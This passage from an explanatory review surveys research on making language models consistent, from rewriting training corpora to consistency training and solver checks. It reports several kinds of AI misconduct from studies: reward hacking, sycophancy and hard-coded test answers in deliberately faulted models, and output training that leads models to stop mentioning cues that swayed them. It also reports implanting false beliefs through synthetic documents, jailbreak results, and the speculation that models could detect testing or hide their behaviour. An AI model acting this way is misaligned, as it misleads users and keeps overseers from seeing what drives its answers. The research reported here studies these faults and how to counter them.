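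This plan is about accuracy, and it would remove contradictions only to the extent that Grok's own judgements were consistent. If Grok rewrites each page in a separate run, no step compares the new pages on Marie Curie and the Second World War. The first could say that she died in 1934 while the second mentions her research during that war. Rechecking each page with the same model would catch mistakes it makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time.

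New material can add errors too. Musk asked users of X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real.

The closest public result is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that its articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia for adapted content. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the site grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than six million by August 2026. But they found no sign that any article had changed since 24 April, and the entry on SpaceX still did not mention that the company had gone public in June.

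Before the updates stopped, Grok reviewed its own proposed edits. The Columbia Journalism Review found that it accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70 percent of the edits people suggested. Grok therefore rejected some of its own proposals, but the acceptance rate does not show whether it rejected the right ones.

There is little sign that xAI retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (July 2026) lists public internet data as the main source and says that synthetic data served "targeted training objectives". The company, now called SpaceXAI, updated the summary in August, adding that synthetic data helps where specialised data is scarce, for example in some languages and formats. Neither version mentions a rewritten corpus, but both list internally generated data as a source without giving its amount, so some rewriting could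 have taken place.

Musk was still concerned about data quality in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he said engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the data for one stage of Grok 4.8's post-training. That is a much smaller job than correcting everything people have written.

Synthetic data is common. Kieran Maynard's comparison of developers' published training summaries lists Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that use it. One use is rephrasing, in which a model restates existing pretraining text in another style. Unlike Musk's plan, rephrasing is supposed to preserve what the text claims, so if two pages disagree about when Curie died, faithful rephrasings of them will disagree too. Rephrasing could still help with facts learned in only one direction, if some of the new versions reverse the order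 of a name and a description. Golovneva and colleagues used reversed copies of training text for a similar purpose.

Tests of rewritten text usually measure accuracy. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ToEdit, which changes individual tokens in existing text. It raised a small Qwen model's average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 71.1 to 72.0 percent, about as much as training on human data did. These scores do not measure whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Nobody appears to have published a consistency test of Grokipedia, or of a model before and after training on a corrected corpus.

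### Adding the consequences of known facts

Training a model on a statement raises the statement's probability, but not necessarily the probability of what it entails. Everything that a set of statements entails is called its deductive closure. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a model write out the consequences of statements and then trained it on those consequences.

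Suppose the model produces the false seed statement "Curie died in 1944". The model is prompted for a statement that follows from the seed, and prompted again for one that contradicts it. It then estimates separately how likely each of the three statements is to be true.

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Curie died in 1944 | The seed itself | 0.6 |
| Curie was alive in 1940 | Follows from it | 0.3 |
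| Curie died in 1934 | Contradicts it | 0.8 |

The method multiplies the probabilities of the labels in each consistent combination and picks the combination with the highest product. Choosing the likelier label for each statement separately would make the seed and the third statement both true, which is impossible. If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the best combination makes the second false and the third true, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the seed, which was the model's original claim, and trains the model on the correct date. For fact-checking tasks, it also trains the model to answer "False" to the rejected statements.

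If the seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its label as true and discards anything that conflicts with it. Developers can add new information in the same way.

The consistency check compares each generated statement only with the seed. If the model had also generated "Curie died in 1920" and assigned it a high probability, the method could reject the seed and accept both 1920 and 1934 as the year of her death. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the method to only one layer of implications.

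Akyürek and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a model can become more accurate by training on its own text, even though wrong seeds can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose at least 80 percent of the seeds that lead to a certain question are right, and seeing a correct seed raises the model's chance of answering that question correctly from 40 to more than 50 percent. Even if wrong seeds never led to a right answer, more than 40 percent (0.8 × 50) of the generated answers would be right, so training on them would help. The proof covers a simplified version of the method, with no consistency check and unlimited generated text, and does not apply where most of the seeds are wrong.

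The experiments used Llama-2-7B, which is now very old. On a test of factual claims, its accuracy rose from 71.7 percent with ordinary prompting to 83.5 percent after training on seeds it had written itself. Without the consistency check, it reached 77.5 percent.

Akyürek and colleagues also measured contradictions, using 250 pairs of similar claims. Each pair had one true claim and one false one, such as the claims that the actor Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland. They published the first two columns below, and the other two follow from their accuracy figures.

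| Training | Called both true (%) | Labelled both correctly (%) | Called both false (%) | Labelled both wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 20.4 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Contradictions only | 12.0 | 47.6 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 49.6 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

With the full method, the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4 to 19.2 percent. This drop overstates the improvement, because the model also called both claims false more often. Calling both false is a mistake but not a contradiction, since Zendaya could have been raised in a third country. Training on the seeds alone achieved most of the reduction, so the generated consequences added little here.

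Synthetic data made more difference when the model had to learn something new. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. After ordinary training on ten new facts, the model answered 0.7 percent of questions about such consequences correctly. When it first combined each new fact with related knowledge and trained on the results, it answered 41.7 percent correctly. With 1,000 new facts, the best version of the method reached only 15.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ordinary training.

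The method also weakened the reversal curse, in effect by having the model write some of the missing reversed sentences itself. After training on statements that named a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent after ordinary training. The gains were much smaller when the model learned to link a name to a description, or a description to a name, and was then tested in the opposite order.

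### Designing a consistent corpus

Correcting ordinary text requires someone to decide what is true. An artificial language avoids this problem, because its designers can state every rule and check every text. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained a group of models they call Rankers on the language about players' heights from their work on simulated authors.

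Besides transitivity, the language has only three rules. Nobody is taller than themselves, two players cannot each be taller than the other, and if one player is taller than another, the second is shorter than the first.

As in the earlier study, the models were inconsistent after training on consistent texts and became more consistent when they trained on their own writing. A developer who removed every contradiction from each training document could therefore still end up with an inconsistent model.

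The new question was whether a model could learn a fact without making its other beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all six possible height rankings of three players, A, B and C. The probability that A is taller than C is then 1/2. If the model learns that A is taller than B, three rankings remain, and A is taller than C in two of them, so the probability should rise to 2/3. If it then learns that B is taller than C, the probability should rise to 1. Philosophers call this updating conditionalization.

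After receiving new evidence, the Rankers adjusted their other beliefs roughly according to this rule, as long as they kept training on their own text. When Betz and Richardson turned off this self-training, the models did not keep their beliefs coherent in the same way. Evidently, the models had to write out and learn some of what followed from a new fact to bring their other beliefs into line with it.

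Betz and Richardson conclude that language models can acquire advanced rational skills purely by learning to predict words. Their experiment supports this for a very simple language with a short list of rules. Ordinary language has no such list, and nobody could check a large body of English text for every possible contradiction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how learning works than about how to build a commercial training corpus.

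### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Synthetic document finetuning applies the same idea to a single fact in ordinary language. It trains a model on thousands of documents that all take the same claim for granted, whereas deductive closure training uses single statements. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

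They began with several paragraphs describing a world where the claim was true, which had to cover the claim's consequences. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, the description would have to specify whether the length of the year changed. A model then chose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and finally criticised and revised them.

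The training mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

A model that has only memorised a sentence will repeat it when asked, so Slocum and colleagues tested three aspects of what they call belief depth.

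| Aspect | What they tested | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Whether the model uses the fact where it matters only indirectly | Writing code for a smart oven, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Robustness | Whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument | A four-turn debate with a model that points out contradictions |
| Internal representation | Whether activity inside the model resembles its activity for facts it learned normally | A small program that separates true statements from false ones |

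They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility and compared the method with stating the facts in the system prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. The edited models rarely used the facts in related tasks. The prompted models did use them, but often gave them up when another model argued against them.

Synthetic documents usually produced a belief that passed both kinds of test. The trained models kept most of the implanted beliefs even when the system prompt told them they had just learned something false. In debates, they often defended the belief with supporting details from the invented world. Training on varied documents spread the belief more widely than training on paraphrases of the original description. The scores leave out answers that the judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated ambiguous, so they may overstate how firm some beliefs are.

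The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly described it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had therefore created a contradiction. Correcting a false belief could cause the same problem if the model's other knowledge still supports the old belief.

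These results also show that consistent text can be false. Many of the false beliefs were general, stable and well supported by other things the model had learned. Krestnikov's small models likewise did not favor the truth over a coherent false rule. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method could be used to make misinformation more consistent.

The failure to implant the false gravity law is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a model's existing knowledge makes it harder to implant claims that clearly conflict with it. But Slocum and colleagues changed one fact at a time in a model that had already learned from ordinary text. Rewriting the whole corpus could remove both the evidence against a false claim and the claims that compete with it.

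### Training repeatedly on model output

When each new model trains on text generated by the last one, information can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a claim appears in 1 percent of a model's texts, and its successor trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 contains the claim is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and in that case the successor cannot pass it on. Real training sets are far larger, but some facts in them are so rare that they can still be lost this way.

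A collapsing model could look more consistent because it loses unusual opinions along with unusual facts. A test for contradictions would not detect this loss, which is another reason to measure a model's factual knowledge as well as its consistency.

Whether collapse occurs depends on how developers use the synthetic text. Luo and colleagues review studies in which retaining the original human data in the training set kept errors within bounds, and others in which checking the synthetic text prevented collapse. They also cite work in which collapse persisted unless the share of synthetic data shrank toward zero. Musk's plan to retrain on the rewritten text would be riskier if that text replaced the original. SpaceXAI says public internet data is still Grok's main source of training data.

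An average score can hide declines in individual skills. Luo and colleagues estimated how well Llama 3 8B had mastered various skills in school mathematics before and after training on synthetic data. Some skills that were already strong improved, such as handling data and money, while weak ones such as algebra got weaker. A model that generates its own exercises tends to train on what it already does well.

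They have the model write problems that target its weaknesses, then keep those to which it gives several plausible answers. A stronger model checks the answers. This raised the small Qwen model's average from 71.1 to 72.9 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for human data. The gain is modest, but it shows that synthetic text does not always make a model worse.

Using several models to write the training text also helps keep a model's output varied, though not nearly as varied as human text does. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained Llama models on answers from people, from one model or from four. They then used the original Llama model to measure the perplexity of what each trained model wrote. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. For the smaller Llama, the average was 1.30 before training, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38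 after training on four models' answers and 2.68 after training on people's. Using several models might also bring back contradictions, because different models can disagree about the facts, but Schaffelder and Gatt did not measure this.

Training a model on its own unchecked text can sometimes improve it. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues had a small Qwen model write text without a prompt and then trained it on that text. The model improved on some tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, although its largest gain in mathematics faded as training continued. The same procedure did not improve a small Llama model's mathematics. The small Qwen model benefited less from text by a larger, closely related Qwen model than from its own text, and even less from text by a newer, stronger Qwen model.

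Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that such training brings out abilities the model already has. This would fit the Rankers, which had learned to draw conclusions before their own text made them more consistent. Their explanation also suggests that no single corrected corpus would suit every model equally well. However, the study measured performance on standard tests, not whether the models contradicted themselves less.

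### Disagreement worth keeping

Removing disagreement from the training text can also remove real uncertainty. Suppose the evidence gives one date for an event a 60 percent chance of being right and another date 40 percent. A model that reports those probabilities has an expected Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast, where lower is better) of 0.24. If a rewritten corpus gives only the likelier date, the model may learn to state it with certainty. It would still be coherent, but it would be overconfident, and its expected score would rise to 0.40.

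Rewriting can also hide where a claim came from. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to favor claims that appear often or come from sources that look reliable. If a rewriter puts every page into the same confident style, the model may lose the cues that make some sources look more reliable than others.

A careful rewriter could avoid some of this by saying who holds each view. "Most historians date the start of the war to 1939, but some date it to 1931" reports a disagreement without contradicting itself, and historians on either side could accept it. But someone still has to judge which disagreements are reasonable. Few people would want an encyclopedia to treat whether second-hand smoke is harmful as an open question.

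Deductive closure training has the same difficulty, because it labels every statement as either true or false. Akyürek and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version that would calculate a probability for each statement instead. This could keep the uncertainty while removing the contradictions.

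## Training and checking a model for consistency across its answers

Even with better training text, standard training scores each answer alone, as Pres and colleagues observe. Developers can instead train a model on a score that covers several answers at once, or check its answers for contradictions after it gives them.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for the right final answer made them more accurate, but their written reasoning then agreed with their answers less often. The researchers added a reward for giving the same correct answer when the options appeared in a new order. This restored the agreement and raised accuracy by a further 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics.

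### Scoring several answers together

Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function, φ, which takes related questions together with the model's answers. In its simplest form, it returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Training then maximises

L(θ) + λ × (average of φ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L(θ) is the ordinary training score and λ sets how much consistency counts. The average covers answers sampled from the model.

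Suppose the ordinary training data include the question "When did Marie Curie die?" but not the paraphrase "What was the year of Marie Curie's death?" The model answers each question with either 1934 or 1944, and φ is 0 if the two answers match. The ordinary score is the logarithm of the probability of "1934" on the first question, and λ is 1.

| Probability of "1934", original | Probability of "1934", paraphrase | Ordinary score | Average φ | Total |
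|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.02 | −4.63 |

In the first row, the answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so φ averages −0.42. Training can improve the total by making the model answer the paraphrase as it answers the original. But φ is just as high when the model consistently answers 1944, as in the last row, and only the ordinary score is higher for the right date.

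The second row still has a penalty because two sampled answers can differ by chance, even though the wording makes no difference to the model's probabilities. This version of φ therefore rewards certainty as well as agreement. If the evidence left the date in doubt, a model that gave both questions the same 60–40 split would average −0.48, and it could improve its score by becoming overconfident.

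Suppose φ is −1 if the model calls both of the contradictory statements "Curie died in 1934" and "Curie was alive in 1940" true, and 0 otherwise. If it independently calls the first true with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, it accepts both 54 percent of the time, so φ averages −0.54. Once the model has learned from the ordinary data that the first statement is true, it can improve φ only by rejecting the second. If the data mention neither, it can improve φ by rejecting either one.

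The answer should stay the same across the paraphrases, a property called invariance. Pres and colleagues treat the contradictory statements as a case of equivariance, meaning that the answer should change in step with the question. Their rule for this case requires the two answers to contradict each other. This works in their example, where the model has just learned that one statement is true. Applied more generally, the rule would penalise a model for correctly rejecting both "Curie died in 1920" and "Curie died in 1944".

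Developers can use φ as a reward, or they can generate answers, use φ to discard the inconsistent ones and train on the rest. Pres and colleagues consider deductive closure training, which trains a model on the consequences of known statements, close to the second approach. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, a more direct method whose training loss raises the probability that a model's beliefs obey a given list of logical constraints.

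### Agreement without content

Like many consistency tests, φ gives a perfect score to a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. Under the rule for Curie's death, a model that called both statements false would also get a perfect score. Pres and colleagues call such solutions degenerate and suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

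The ordinary score helps only where the training data cover the question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. For open-ended questions with many valid answers, the researchers dropped the accuracy reward and trained for similarity alone. A model could earn that reward by giving answers that are all vague.

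As with contradictory forecasts, requiring consistency doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), φ compares a model's stated rules with its behaviour. If a model says it refuses some requests but then complies with them, training may teach it to refuse them or to loosen its stated rule to match its behaviour. Either change makes the model consistent, but a developer who wanted it to refuse would accept only the first.

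Training can control which answers change by holding some of them fixed. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a text breaks any of several rules. Such a model may find that a text breaks one rule but, in a separate session, pass the same text under the whole set. The researchers rewarded overall verdicts that matched the original model's verdicts on the single rules, and penalised changes to the single-rule verdicts. They had first tried training on consistent examples, but these were hard to collect because the models were so often inconsistent, and the trained models did poorly on new scenarios.

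### Training a model to ignore a cue

Pres and colleagues ran no experiments, so the evidence comes from studies of narrower methods, most of which target invariance. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. They then added a remark to each question suggesting a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give its original reasoning and answer despite the remark. Because the suggestion was sometimes right, the model could not succeed by always rejecting the suggested option.

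The table shows how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it instead shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had further training on its own answers to questions without cues.

| Cue | Before (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
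| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue helped with most of the others, and the control accounts for only part of the improvement. The training did not reduce the effect of changing the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because reordering adds no text for the model to ignore. If so, the model learned to disregard a certain kind of remark, which is a much narrower skill than giving consistent answers.

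Irpan and colleagues compared this output training with activation training, which gives the model a question with and without the cue and adjusts the weights to make its internal activity similar in the two cases. Activation training compares the activity only over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, and it doesn't use any answers. They also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

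| Measure | Before (%) | Output training (%) | Activation training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Right answers on MMLU, no suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm test) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

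Output training stopped nearly all of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, since these requests were written to look harmful. The model's resistance to suggestions improved only slightly, partly because it was already high. Gemma 3 27B's resistance rose from 67.8 percent to about 80 percent with either method.

The training answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist suggestions, with answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets, its MMLU score fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. A model's own answers are good targets only if it behaves well without a suggestion or jailbreak in the prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe, so for the jailbreak experiments they kept only the requests the model had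 originally refused.

### Hidden influence

Output training has a less obvious drawback. The target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. A model that learns to copy such answers also learns not to write "the user thinks the answer is B", whether or not the user's opinion still affects it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that, after output training, both models they tested mentioned the cue in fewer of the cases where it had changed their answer. This would make it harder to tell from the models' reasoning what influenced an answer.

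Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If p is the rate with the cue and q the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

−(p − q) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. If p is 40 percent and q is 5 percent, following the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reward disappears when the rates are equal, so a model that is equally unsure with and without the cue has no incentive to become more certain. The model remains free to discuss the cue in its reasoning.

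Output training reduced the influence of the cue used in training more than rate matching did. On other cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching reduced the average influence for GPT-OSS-20B. With rate matching, neither model mentioned the other cues significantly less often, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output training, but it sampled 256 responses to each and took much more computation.

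### Guided answers to paraphrases

A developer can also train a small model on synthetic data made up of a stronger model's consistent answers. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write four paraphrases of each question, answer each one and shorten the answers to a word or two. They then gave GPT-4 these short answers alongside the known correct answer and had it choose the best for each paraphrase. They trained two small Llama models on the resulting question-answer pairs.

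A classifier scored consistency by judging whether the answers to different paraphrases entailed each other. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary training without the guided answers raised the score on new questions from 0.216 to 0.501, and training with them raised it to 0.531, so most of the gain did not depend on the guidance. With a form of training that uses less compute and adjusts far fewer weights, the score reached only 0.236 without guidance and 0.270 with it.

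Greater consistency also did little to improve accuracy. Human graders judged 49.9 percent of Llama 2 7B's answers correct before training, 52.3 percent after training without guidance and 53.1 percent after training with guidance. The trained models did clearly worse on a standard test of school mathematics. These models are small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### Faults that consistency training strengthens

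All of these methods assume that the answer a model settles on is a good one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it is not. They gave open models a fault, applied consistency training and measured whether the fault became more or less common. The study covered seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights, seven training methods and 602 runs.

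The researchers induced four faults. In reward hacking, models exploited flaws in how a task was scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests. In emergent misalignment, models trained on harmful advice about one subject, such as risky investments, became misaligned on other subjects too. To induce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on conversations in which the model agreed with users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then agreed with wrong answers as well. The last fault was a false association in restaurant reviews between mentioning "ambiance" and a particular range of scores.

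Five of the methods trained the model on new answers it had written. In one, the model wrote three answers to each question and kept the one it gave the highest probability. Another kept an answer only if the model gave an equivalent one in a different format, such as with written-out reasoning. The other three picked among answers produced by different decoding methods, had the model revise a draft, or had it grade its own answer. The remaining two methods were output training and activation training.

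| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods (%) | Average change, output training (points) | Average change, activation training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| False association | 50 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training mostly weakened reward hacking and emergent misalignment but strengthened sycophancy. Activation training increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. Output training increased it in 13 of 20, which could be chance.

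These results seem to conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions were usually free of sycophancy. The deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic even on neutral questions, so training spread the sycophancy further. This explanation is plausible, but the published example of a neutral question asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which contains no opinion for a model to agree with. Any sycophancy in the answer would have to take another form, such as praise.

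### Why stable faults survive

A model that makes the same error every time will pass a consistency check. Suppose researchers ask a model each question twice, in different formats, and train it only on answers that match. A sycophantic model wrongly replies "Yes, that's right" 70 percent of the time and gives the correct answer otherwise. Both replies will be wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both correct with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 84 percent of the matching answers used for training will be wrong.

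Another model might cheat 70 percent of the time but pick at random among ten tricks. The chance that two of its answers match because both use the same trick is 0.049, and the chance that they match because both are honest is 0.09, so only 35 percent of the training answers will be cheating. The filter therefore makes this fault less common, although it made the first one more common.

Africa and Mani found some support for this explanation. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote training answers to the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. But comparing two models gives only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one model.

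Filtering also cannot be the whole explanation. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more or less common depending on whether higher-scoring answers have it more or less often. In their data, the scores were barely related to the faults, and choosing among more answers did not reliably weaken reward hacking. Training on a single answer, with no selection, worked about as well.

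As a control, the researchers trained faulty models on their own most likely answers without any consistency method. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy by 0.7. When the models revised their answers before training, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. Further training on a model's own text alone can therefore weaken some faults, while choosing or revising answers seems to strengthen sycophancy. But a fall of 7.1 points is far too small to explain the drops of around 50 points in reward hacking after output and activation training.

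### What deliberately flawed models can show

Researchers who induce a fault know exactly what to look for, but the induced fault may not resemble one that develops in ordinary training. A habit a model has just learned from a small set of examples may be easy to remove with almost any further training. If so, the reward hacking results could be too optimistic about faults that build up over long post-training. Africa and Mani also used other language models to judge many of the answers, and they did not test deliberate deception, which they expect to be a stable fault.

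The effects of consistency training also depend on the type and size of the model. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in those that had only been through pretraining, but lowered it by 0.2 points in those that had been post-trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use. In a small set of runs with 70-billion-weight models, consistency training made reward hacking more common, whereas it usually made reward hacking less common in smaller models.

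Other safety behaviour can also change. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards. Retesting is useful even if their explanation is wrong, because the experiments show that behaviour can change in either direction.

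Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. They do not think this risk outweighs the benefits, because a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. But a model could also become consistent in hiding what it does, and no experiment described here tests which outcome is more likely.

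### Checking and repairing answers

Developers can also look for contradictions while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Cheng and colleagues trace this approach to BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stored a model's answers and used a solver to reverse those that clashed with the rest. People had to write its logical rules. ConCoRD, from 2022, used another language model to work out how the answers were related.

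Salla and colleagues developed a more recent version for their case files. Suppose the two meetings in their scheduling example have six and seven participants and use a room that holds ten people. The model answers that the meetings overlap, and later that the room never exceeds its capacity.

As in the researchers' test for contradictions, the model turns each answer except "unknown" into a formula, which they call a commitment. The solver checks each new commitment against the premises and the earlier commitments. Here the answer about capacity fails the check, because 13 people cannot fit in the room.

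The solver then identifies a set of commitments that cannot all be true, here the two about overlap and capacity. The system shows this conflict to the model and asks for a repair. The model can change its latest answer, weaken the formula or withdraw an earlier answer, and the solver checks the result. Among the repairs that work, the system prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown".

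The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1. The number of changes is how many commitments would still have to change, on average, to make a set consistent.

| Method | Questions right (%) | Sets consistent (%) | Changes needed per set | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80 | 56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Written-out reasoning | 84 | 60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86 | 63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
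| Solver check only | 82 | 88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85 | 94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Checking and repair raised the average share of consistent sets from 52 to 91 percent across five models. But the researchers set aside only a tenth of their 390 case files for testing. If the scores come from those files alone, they are based on about 39 files, each with several sets of questions.

The solver improved consistency much more than accuracy. With repair, DeepSeek-R1 answered 15 percent of questions wrongly but contradicted itself in only 6 percent of sets. Even if the wrong answers fell in as few sets as possible, about 9 percent of sets would be consistent but contain mistakes. If the errors were independent, this would be true of about half the sets.

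Most of the gain came from the check alone, which withdraws a conflicting answer by changing it to "unknown". Salla and colleagues say the system did not succeed by answering "unknown" more often, but their figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. In a second comparison, the check raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62 to 92 percent. Withdrawing just one answer in each newly consistent set should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about six points, but that share rose by only one point.

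A consistency check can also replace "unknown" with a definite answer. Huang and colleagues compare a model's answer about a statement with its answer about the negation. If the first answer is "unknown" but the second is correctly that the premises rule out the negation, the statement must follow from the premises. Their method reduced needless "unknown" answers in both models they tested.

### Where translation into logic fails

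A solver checks formulas, so its result is reliable only if the model's answers have been translated into formulas accurately. In a manual check, Salla and colleagues found that about 93 percent of the formulas captured what the model had answered. Most of the faulty formulas included irrelevant variables or left out something that followed from several steps of reasoning. One reversed or blurred the meaning of a hypothetical question.

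The researchers report that every failure in this sample led the system to answer "unknown", which is safe. But a wrong translation can also produce a well-formed formula. Their example asks whether two meetings "can" overlap. If the system turns "yes" into a formula stating that they do overlap, the solver may find a contradiction that the model never made. The solver could also miss a real contradiction if the formula left out an important condition. Solvers can also run out of time on complicated cases, and the system then answers "unknown".

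Applying the method to open conversation adds further problems. *LogicVault* stores a model's earlier answers as formulas and checks each new answer against them. It also has a procedure for real changes in the world, since a statement that was true last week may be false today. The stored list grows with every answer. Checking only pairs can miss conflicts, because three statements can be inconsistent together even when any two are compatible. Twenty statements have 190 pairs but more than a million subsets. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) shows that checking a whole collection with a language model is impractical in general, but manageable when each conflict involves only a few statements.

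Some systems have a language model judge whether two answers conflict, instead of using formal logic. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that repairs based on such judgements raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models. Salla and colleagues gained far more with a solver, but their tests were different and supplied all the premises.

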